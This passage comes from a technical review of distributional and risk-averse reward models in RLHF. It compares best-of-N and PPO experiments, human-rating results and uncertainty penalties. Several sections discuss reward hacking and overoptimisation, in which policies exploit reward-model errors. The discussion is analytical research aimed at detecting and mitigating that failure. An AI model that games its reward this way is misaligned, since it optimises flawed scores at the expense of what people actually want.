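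In that version, a language model rewrites each candidate several times, eight by default, without changing its meaning. A scalar Skywork reward model, rather than a distributional one, scores the original and the rewrites, and the standard deviation of these scores is the risk measure. Zou and colleagues report that this adds about 2% to the running time. That figure probably covers only the scoring, because 16 candidates with eight rewrites each would require generating 128 additional texts.

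The paraphrase measure partly tracks human disagreement. Its rank correlation with the raters' standard deviation was 0.65, or 0.41 after adjusting for average reward and length. Of the 100 prompts with the highest paraphrase spread, 64 were also among the 100 on which raters disagreed most, compared with 20 expected by chance.

Variation in the reward model's score across paraphrases did not always match disagreement among raters. When a prompt asked what position a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place, the score changed considerably with the wording, although the raters agreed almost completely. Another response stopped before giving the final answer to a probability question. Its paraphrases received similar scores, but the raters disagreed, perhaps over how much credit an unfinished answer deserved.

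In five automated comparisons, the tie-breaking rule lowered the average reward by 0.07 to 0.14, as expected from a rule that sometimes passes over the highest-scoring response. When people judged the choices, however, the average rating rose by 0.52. This rise suggests that the rule mainly corrected the reward model's errors, passing over many responses that the model had overrated. If the model had exactly predicted each response's true average rating, choosing the highest-scoring response would have given the best possible average, and no penalty could have improved it.

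The rule also helped where paraphrase spread was a poor guide to disagreement. Zou and colleagues grouped prompts by the gap between the paraphrase spread and the raters' standard deviation, and measured the average rating minus 1.99 standard deviations. The rule raised this score by 0.85 where the two spreads matched best and by 0.65 where they matched worst, so its benefit doesn't depend mainly on identifying responses that people disagree about.

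The fall in the raters' standard deviation, from 1.00 to 0.65 on the most contested fifth of prompts, is more direct evidence about disagreement. If the researchers selected these prompts because raters had disagreed about the originally chosen response, some of that fall would occur even if the selection rule did nothing to reduce disagreement. A standard deviation calculated from five ratings depends partly on chance, so an unusually high value will tend to be followed by a lower one. Selecting the prompts with one group of raters and measuring the change with another would remove this effect.

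### How large was the improvement?

Zou and colleagues give conflicting figures for the improvement from the tie-breaking rule. The main results imply a gain of 0.52 points, and the five groups of prompts have the same average gain. But a second analysis, which they describe as using the same human ratings, gives a gain of only 0.13 points. The five groups total 155 wins, 301 ties and 44 losses, while the second analysis has 259 wins, 166 ties and 75 losses. A different definition of a tie could explain the difference in counts but not the difference in average gain.

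Every analysis favours the tie-breaking rule, but the size of its gain on the most contested fifth is similarly uncertain. The gain is 0.72 points in the main results, 1.04 in the analysis by level of disagreement and 0.35 in the second analysis. Part of the difference may come from how Zou and colleagues define this group. They use the paraphrase spread in one place, the raters' standard deviation on the original choice in another, and the largest variance among all the candidates in a third.

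The type of paraphrase also affected the average rating. General paraphrases gave 8.08, paraphrases that specifically remove flattery, excess length and rigid formatting gave 7.84, and a mixture of the two gave 7.96.

### Who gains from the safer choice

Human ratings can show who gains and who loses when a rule changes the response. One prompt asked whether the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, violates the rights of Americans. The response with the highest average reward argued forcefully against the agency, while the tie-breaking rule chose a calmer account of its legal basis. If the ratings are listed in the same order for both responses, the five people rated them as follows:

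| Rater | Highest average reward | Tie-breaking rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 5.0 | 7.2 |

The paper gives the second average as 7.6, but the individual ratings average 7.2. The first rater, who had praised the original response's directness, rated the new one two points lower, and the other four rated it one to seven points higher. A scalar gold model would show only the rise in the average, not that the new choice mostly helped people who disliked the original and was moderately worse for someone who liked it.

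In another example, both responses correctly explained how to transpose a product of matrices, but one was much longer. The long one received ratings from 3 to 8 and the short one only 7s and 8s. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that verbosity often causes disagreement. In a third example, a user requested the third verse of a song that doesn't have one, and the response with the highest average reward offered lyrics anyway. Its ratings ranged from 3 to 6, but correcting the user was better mainly because it avoided this error, which had little to do with protecting people with unusual tastes.

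These examples were chosen to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often each kind of improvement occurs. The overall results don't show this either. Zou and colleagues report that the average rating on the worst 10% of prompts rose from 6.73 to 7.62, but this doesn't tell us whether the least satisfied people benefited. Tracking each rater's gains and losses across all the prompts would show whether the same people are repeatedly worse off.

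### Were the prompts contested?

The four experiments differ in how much real disagreement they involved and in whether their judges could detect it.

| Experiment | Reward model making the choice | Judge | Disagreement in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and harmful pairs | Scalar and distributional | Safety labels | Conflict between two labelling goals |
| Gold-model selection | Scalar and distributional | One scalar reward model | Not measured |
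| Diffusion model benchmarks | Mainly distributional | Correct answers and single labels | Little or not measured |
| Human ratings | Scalar, with paraphrases | Five people per response | Mostly mild |

The three experiments with distributional reward models used judges that couldn't show when opinion was divided. The one experiment with a human panel measured risk with a scalar model, so none of these experiments had a panel of people judge a distributional model's choices.

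Even in the human-rating experiment, most prompts caused little disagreement. On the most contested fifth of prompts, the average standard deviation was 1.00, the same as for ratings of 7, 7, 8, 9 and 9. In a separate analysis, Zou and colleagues had people rate five candidates for each prompt and recorded the variance of the most divisive one. That variance averaged 0.65 for MT-Bench and 0.74 for AlpacaEval, another set of user requests (standard deviations of about 0.8 and 0.9). By contrast, annotators' helpfulness scores differed by at least two points on 43.5% of HelpSteer2 responses, even though the scale was only half as long.

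The raters' training may have contributed to this agreement. Zou and colleagues recruited people with different backgrounds, but then had them score shared examples and gave them feedback to align how they interpreted the rating scale. This makes the ratings more consistent, but it may remove some of the differences that the experiment was meant to study. The argument about the ATF, which received ratings from 1 to 9, was far from typical.

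A real benefit could also go undetected if few of the test prompts are contested. In Zhang and colleagues' data, about one pair in eight had annotators with significant preferences for opposite responses. If a distributional model improved ratings by half a point on such prompts and had no effect elsewhere, the average over all prompts would rise by only 0.06 points. Little or no gain on an ordinary mix of prompts is therefore weak evidence that modelling disagreement doesn't help.

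A stronger experiment would use one panel to find contested prompts and another to rate the chosen responses, and would record who gave each rating. It would compare a distributional model's mean and risk-averse scores with a scalar model trained on the same labels, including any anchor labels. It would also apply the paraphrase penalty to the scalar model, since that penalty seems to correct errors without a learned distribution. If the distributional model still selected better responses for the least satisfied raters, its learned spread would be the most likely reason.

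## PPO training experiments

The three experiments in the table used PPO to train language models against distributional rewards. The last column shows whether PPO maximised only the mean reward or also took the spread into account.

| Experiment | Policy | Training prompts | KL coefficient | Judge | Reward used in PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | OPT 2.7B, OPT 6.7B, Llama 2 7B | HH-RLHF | Not reported | Commercial language model, people | Mean |
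| Fang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 20,000 from Unified-Feedback | 0.02 | UltraRM-13b | Probably the mean |
| Wang, He and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B | 62,880 from UltraFeedback | Not reported | GPT-4.1 | Mean |

Fang and colleagues describe quantile scores only for best-of-N, so their PPO runs presumably used the mean.

### Ensembles

Researchers first penalised spread in reward scores during PPO to guard against estimation uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models that differed only in random seed. They optimised a policy against either the lowest of the models' scores or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They used Gao and colleagues' gold-model design and added 25% label noise. Both rules reduced overoptimisation in PPO compared with a single reward model, and combining either rule with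 a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering the gold score. The noise consisted of errors around one standard, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people want different things.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found limits to this protection. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning seeds. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors, which produced no spread to penalise.

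Ensembles also require a lot of computation in PPO, since every member has to score every response. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that this is true even when the members are small adapters on a shared language model. It estimates uncertainty from the last-layer embeddings of a single reward model instead. Gaussian reward models also need less computation than ensembles, because one pass through the network gives both the mean and the spread.

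### Rewards from a simulated crowd

Li and colleagues used PPO to maximise the expected reward from DPRM, which predicts how a simulated crowd would divide among six categories. They compared the resulting policies with the original model, with a policy trained on a Bradley-Terry reward, and with policies trained on two other versions of DPRM. One version used cross-entropy as its loss, and the other used a Wasserstein distance that ignored the categories' rewards.

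For each held-out prompt, a commercial language model picked the best of the five policies' responses. It did this in seven roles, including a scientist, a teenager and an artist. The first three rows of the table below show its choices averaged over the roles. The last row shows people's choices on prompts from a different dataset.

| Policy and judge | No PPO | Bradley-Terry | DPRM, cross-entropy | DPRM, Wasserstein | DPRM, optimal transport |
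|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OPT 2.7B, AI judge | 10.9% | 22.0% | 20.6% | 17.7% | 28.9% |
| OPT 6.7B, AI judge | 15.2% | 22.7% | 19.5% | 16.3% | 26.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, AI judge | 14.7% | 18.3% | 18.0% | 20.4% | 28.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, people | 13.6% | 17.0% | 17.8% | 21.9% | 29.7% |

The optimal-transport version won every comparison, but predicting a distribution can't be the whole reason. The cross-entropy version also predicted a distribution from the same crowd labels, but it did slightly worse than Bradley-Terry with the AI judge and only 0.8 points better with human judges.

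The optimal-transport loss may have helped by making the expected reward, the only number PPO uses, more accurate. It weights probability moved between two categories by the difference between their rewards, so it is always at least as large as the error in the expected reward. Reducing the loss therefore limits that error. Cross-entropy does not depend on the categories' rewards.

The AI judge's setup also favoured DPRM, because the judge played the same characters that had supplied DPRM's training labels. The human result avoids this circularity, but it is a single percentage, so we can't tell from it whether people with different preferences chose different policies. The policies also changed little by DPRM's own measure. For Llama 2, the predicted share of people who would find a response helpful and harmless rose from 33.2% to 37.6%, so the experiment provides little evidence about what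 happens under heavy optimization.

### Gaussian rewards with and without anchors

Fang and colleagues provide the most direct test of a learned spread. They used the same 3-billion-parameter reward models as in their best-of-N experiment, all trained on MultiPref. Each PPO run made one pass through 20,000 prompts in about 310 batches of 64. UltraRM-13b scored the policy's responses to 500 held-out prompts every 50 steps.

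Policies trained with the anchored models kept high gold scores throughout. Policies trained with the plain Gaussian or the hard-label Bradley-Terry model deteriorated quickly, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. The best-of-N results had not indicated this, since the plain Gaussian and both Bradley-Terry models had performed about equally well there.

Adding a spread to the reward model was therefore not enough to protect PPO. Fang and colleagues don't list the soft-label Bradley-Terry model among those that quickly degraded. If its policy did hold up better, keeping the vote fractions in an ordinary scalar model gave part of the benefit without a spread or anchor labels. This reading is tentative because they don't discuss that run separately.

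### Labels and the scale of the reward

The hard-label run may have deteriorated because its rewards were on a larger scale. Fang and colleagues found that soft labels produce smaller reward margins, but they used a KL coefficient of 0.02 for every run. If hard labels made every margin three times as large, the hard-label run would be equivalent to a soft-label run with a coefficient of 0.0067. Its policy would move further from the reference model and could start to overoptimize sooner. Best-of-N would show no difference because scaling the rewards doesn't change how responses are ranked. This explanation matches the reported pattern, but it assumes that the training code didn't rescale the rewards.

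Plotting the gold score against KL divergence would test this explanation. Gao and colleagues found that changing the KL penalty mostly moved PPO along the same curve. So if the reward models differ only in scale, the hard-label and soft-label runs should follow one curve, with the hard-label run further along it. A lower curve for the hard-label run would mean that its reward model scores new responses less accurately.

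Another test would be to replace PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In its usual form, GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Tripling every reward then has no effect, so a difference caused only by scale should disappear. But GRPO would also discard some of the information about reward margins that soft labels preserve. If half the responses in a group have one reward and half have another, their normalized rewards are +1 and −1 whether the original margin was 0.4 or 4.

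Hard labels may also cause harm that rescaling can't undo. Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref. If three of four annotators prefer a longer response, a hard-label model is trained as if all four did. PPO can then keep raising the reward by making answers longer, even though one of the four annotators objected to the length.

### Why the plain Gaussian may have failed

The plain Gaussian was also trained on soft labels, so soft labels alone don't guarantee stability. It may have been unstable because PPO used its mean and ignored its spread. Votes determine only the ratio of the gap between the means to the combined spread. The model can therefore fit a 3–1 vote with a gap of 0.67 and a spread of 1, or a gap of 6.7 and a spread of 10, and a policy that maximises the mean responds to the full gap. A soft-label Bradley-Terry model can't inflate the margin this way,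 because only a margin of ln 3, or 1.10, fits the vote. Using only the mean of a model that learned a spread could therefore be worse than using a model without one.

An easy way to test this explanation is to train another policy on a low quantile of the same Gaussian model. If the policy remained stable, the spread would contain useful information that was lost by training on the mean alone. If it still deteriorated, the spread probably failed to identify the responses that the model overrated.

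Anchor labels limit the problem by tying the means to fixed thresholds. They also set the scale of the reward, because the thresholds come from the scores of the judge that supplied the labels. Skywork and the DeepSeek judges score responses differently, so the three anchored models probably gave PPO rewards on different scales. All three were stable, which is some evidence that the anchors didn't work only because their reward scale happened to suit a KL coefficient of 0.02.

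The anchors also brought in the judgments of stronger models. PPO could benefit from these more than best-of-N does, because PPO is more sensitive to occasional large errors. Running PPO directly against the Skywork model that supplied one set of labels would be a useful comparison. That model has 3 billion parameters, like the proxies, so it would take about the same compute to run. If PPO against it produced an equally good policy, a developer who already had the Skywork model would gain little from using it to train an anchored Gaussian.

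### The Diffusion Reward Model

Wang, He and colleagues also tested their reward model with PPO. Each run made one pass through the prompts, in 131 batches of 480. For every response, the diffusion model sampled 32 sets of 19 attribute scores, and PPO maximised the average of all 608 scores. The comparison runs started from the same policy and used two scalar rewards, ArmoRM and FsfairX.

| Policy | Arena-Hard v2 | MT-Bench |
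|---|---:|---:|
| Before PPO | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| PPO with ArmoRM | 1.0 | 71.5 |
| PPO with FsfairX | 1.3 | 73.6 |
| PPO with the Diffusion Reward Model | 2.0 | 74.8 |

PPO raised the MT-Bench score by at least 12 points with each of the three rewards, so the choice of reward mattered much less than whether the policy was trained at all. The policy trained with the diffusion model scored 1.2 points higher than the one trained with FsfairX. The standard MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, so if scores for single answers had a standard deviation of 20 points on this scale, each policy's average over 160 answers would have a standard error of about 1.6. Using the same questions for every policy makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a gap of 1.2 points could easily be due to chance.

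Arena-Hard v2 is even less informative here. Its score is roughly the percentage of comparisons that a model wins against a much stronger one. On the benchmark's 500 main prompts, a score of 2.0 corresponds to about ten wins and a score of 1.3 to six or seven. All four policies lost nearly every comparison, so doubling ArmoRM's score means winning only a few more.

The diffusion model's advantage also depends on the baseline. ArmoRM is the closer match because it learned from the same attribute scores, and it trailed the diffusion model by 3.3 points on MT-Bench. But FsfairX, which supplies the diffusion model's frozen encoder, beat ArmoRM by 2.1 points with an ordinary scalar output. Some of the gap between ArmoRM and the diffusion model could also come from weighting, since ArmoRM weights its attributes according to the prompt, whereas the diffusion model's 19 attributes had equal weight.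 A PPO run with equally weighted ArmoRM attributes would help to isolate this effect.

The diffusion model was moderately slower than FsfairX, taking 64 milliseconds to score a response instead of 39. At those speeds, scoring 62,880 responses one at a time would take about 67 minutes instead of 41. Wang, He and colleagues had found that subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the average reward slightly improved best-of-N, but they didn't use that penalty in PPO. Their PPO result therefore reflects the quality of the average reward and doesn't show whether knowing the spread helps training.

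### Using the spread during training

Hahami and colleagues describe lower rewards for uncertain responses as a natural remedy for reward hacking. PURM, the Gaussian extension of Bradley-Terry from 2025, applies this idea by adding an uncertainty penalty to PPO. Its measure of uncertainty is based on the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 when two distributions are identical and close to 0 when they barely overlap. For two bell curves with means d apart and the same standard deviation s, the coefficient is

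exp(−d² / (8s²))

If the means are 2 apart, the coefficient is 0.61 when s is 1 and 0.95 when s is 3. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number doesn't change the coefficient, so it doesn't depend on the reward's arbitrary scale.

However, overlap also depends on the means. Two narrow curves with the same mean overlap completely, even if all annotators agree about both responses. A penalty based on overlap can therefore fall on a response either because people disagree about it or because its quality is similar to that of other responses. PURM's penalty is meant to keep long training runs from exploiting errors in the reward, so a longer stable run would not show that the policy serves people with minority preferences better.

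*PRISM* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the PRISM dataset of human comparisons, is designed to separate disagreement from uncertainty. It represents each reward as a mixture of several bell curves. The different curves are meant to capture conflicting preferences, while the width of each curve measures uncertainty and determines how much the policy should rely on the reward.

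The earlier polarising response shows why this could matter. Suppose one curve represents the 80% who rate it 1, another the 20% who rate it −2, and each has a standard deviation of 0.2. The distance between the curves contributes 1.44 to the variance, and their widths contribute only 0.04. A penalty on the total variance would treat the response as highly unreliable, whereas a gate based on the widths would treat the model's estimates of both groups' ratings as reliable. The developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each group.

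Zhou and colleagues report less reward hacking and policies that perform better on unfamiliar inputs. But their reward model learns from pairwise comparisons, and groups of annotators can't always be identified from pooled votes. The model's curves might correspond to different kinds of prompt, or to errors, instead of groups of people. Comparing the curves with the votes of known annotators would show how well the model separates the groups.

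Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines the two kinds of uncertainty by giving a reward less weight when an ensemble's value estimates disagree or when annotators' ratings vary. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents than with the baselines. The tests used small grid worlds and simulated robots, with three synthetic annotators, so this figure can't be applied to language models.

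In Singha's setting, the method obtains several ratings for each action it evaluates. During PPO training, a language model writes new responses that nobody has rated, so a reward model would have to predict how much annotators would disagree about them. The method also assumes that larger errors in the reward come with greater uncertainty. This assumption fails when annotators or ensemble members share an error. The method also treats disagreement as a reason to distrust the reward, even when it accurately reflects divided opinion.

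Scaling down uncertain rewards also requires a meaningful zero. Halving a reward of 2 lowers it to 1, but halving a reward of −2 raises it to −1, which makes a bad, uncertain response more attractive. Bradley-Terry rewards have an arbitrary zero, so the same discount could discourage or encourage a response depending on how the developer centred the scores. Subtracting a penalty avoids this problem.

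### Why best-of-N and PPO can rank reward models differently

Fang and colleagues' experiment used best-of-N with at most 64 candidates, which by the usual formula limits the KL divergence from the original model to 3.2 nats. PPO has no such limit, so two reward models that are equally good near the original model can perform very differently once the policy has moved away. Eisenstein and colleagues observed this when reward models with similar accuracy on held-out comparisons gave very different rewards during alignment.

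A rare reward model error can do much more harm in PPO than in best-of-N. Suppose one in 1,000 of the original model's responses has a flaw that the reward model wrongly rewards, scoring these responses 0.2 higher than the rest, which all score the same. Best-of-64 returns a flawed response only if the candidates include one, which happens for about 6% of prompts. With a KL coefficient of 0.02, the policy that maximizes PPO's objective multiplies the odds of a flawed response by e^10, or about 22,000, and produces one 96% of the time. A reward model without this error would therefore give only slightly better results in best-of-N, but far better results after enough PPO training.

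Differences in reward scale between prompts also affect PPO but not best-of-N. If the KL coefficient is 0.02, multiplying the rewards for one kind of prompt by five has the same effect on the optimal policy as lowering the coefficient for those prompts to 0.004. Gaussian reward models trained only on votes are especially prone to these differences in scale.

PPO can also exploit errors in the predicted spread. Training a policy to maximise the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation favours responses with a high mean and a low predicted spread. The reward model will underestimate the spread of some of these responses, perhaps because they are unlike anything in its training data. Best-of-N is less exposed to such errors because it selects from only a few ordinary candidates. The small gains from penalising spread in best-of-N may therefore not carry over to PPO, where the penalty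 could help more at first and then fail as the policy learns to avoid it.

Fang and colleagues' best-of-N and PPO experiments also differ in sampling temperature, which was 1.0 for the best-of-N candidates but is listed as 0.7 for PPO. The lower temperature makes unusual responses less likely. Ranking the reward models within each method is more informative than comparing gold scores between the two methods.

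### Missing controls

Wang, He and colleagues repeated their benchmark tests with ten random seeds, but the seeds affected only how the trained reward model sampled its scores. Fang and colleagues averaged their simulation over 20 seeds, but they don't report a similar average for PPO. Both reward-model training and PPO need repeating, since *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* found that reward models trained independently on the same preferences can disagree substantially. Training three reward models of each design and running PPO three times with each would take nine PPO runs per design. That is feasible with a policy as small as Llama 3.2 1B, and it would show whether the plain Gaussian reliably fails or had one bad run.

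Using the same KL coefficient doesn't make two PPO runs comparable if their rewards have different scales. Researchers could tune the coefficient separately for each reward model until the policies reach the same KL divergence from the reference policy, then compare the policies' quality at several KL values. They should also give each scalar baseline the same supervision as the model it is compared with. The baseline for the anchored models should use anchor labels, and the baseline for DPRM should be trained to predict the simulated crowd's average reward.

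The evaluation also needs prompts that produce disagreement about which response is better. None of the three experiments in the table selected its prompts for disagreement, so averaging over all prompts could hide any benefit on contested ones. Researchers can't use the votes in MultiPref or HelpSteer2 to score a trained policy, because those votes apply to old responses. People have to judge the new responses the policy writes.

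Those judges should come from groups with different preferences, and the results should be reported for each group, because an average can obscure differences between them. With Li and colleagues' simulated roles, the optimal-transport policy won between 22.7% and 30.8% of the Llama 2 comparisons, depending on the role. Real people could differ more.

It would also help to measure how often the trained policy still writes responses that a minority prefers. In the earlier example of a 60–40 vote, the best policy at a KL coefficient of 0.1 favoured the majority's choice by about 58 to 1. At Fang and colleagues' coefficient of 0.02, the odds would be about 640 million to 1, although a run of 310 batches would probably end long before the policy reached them.
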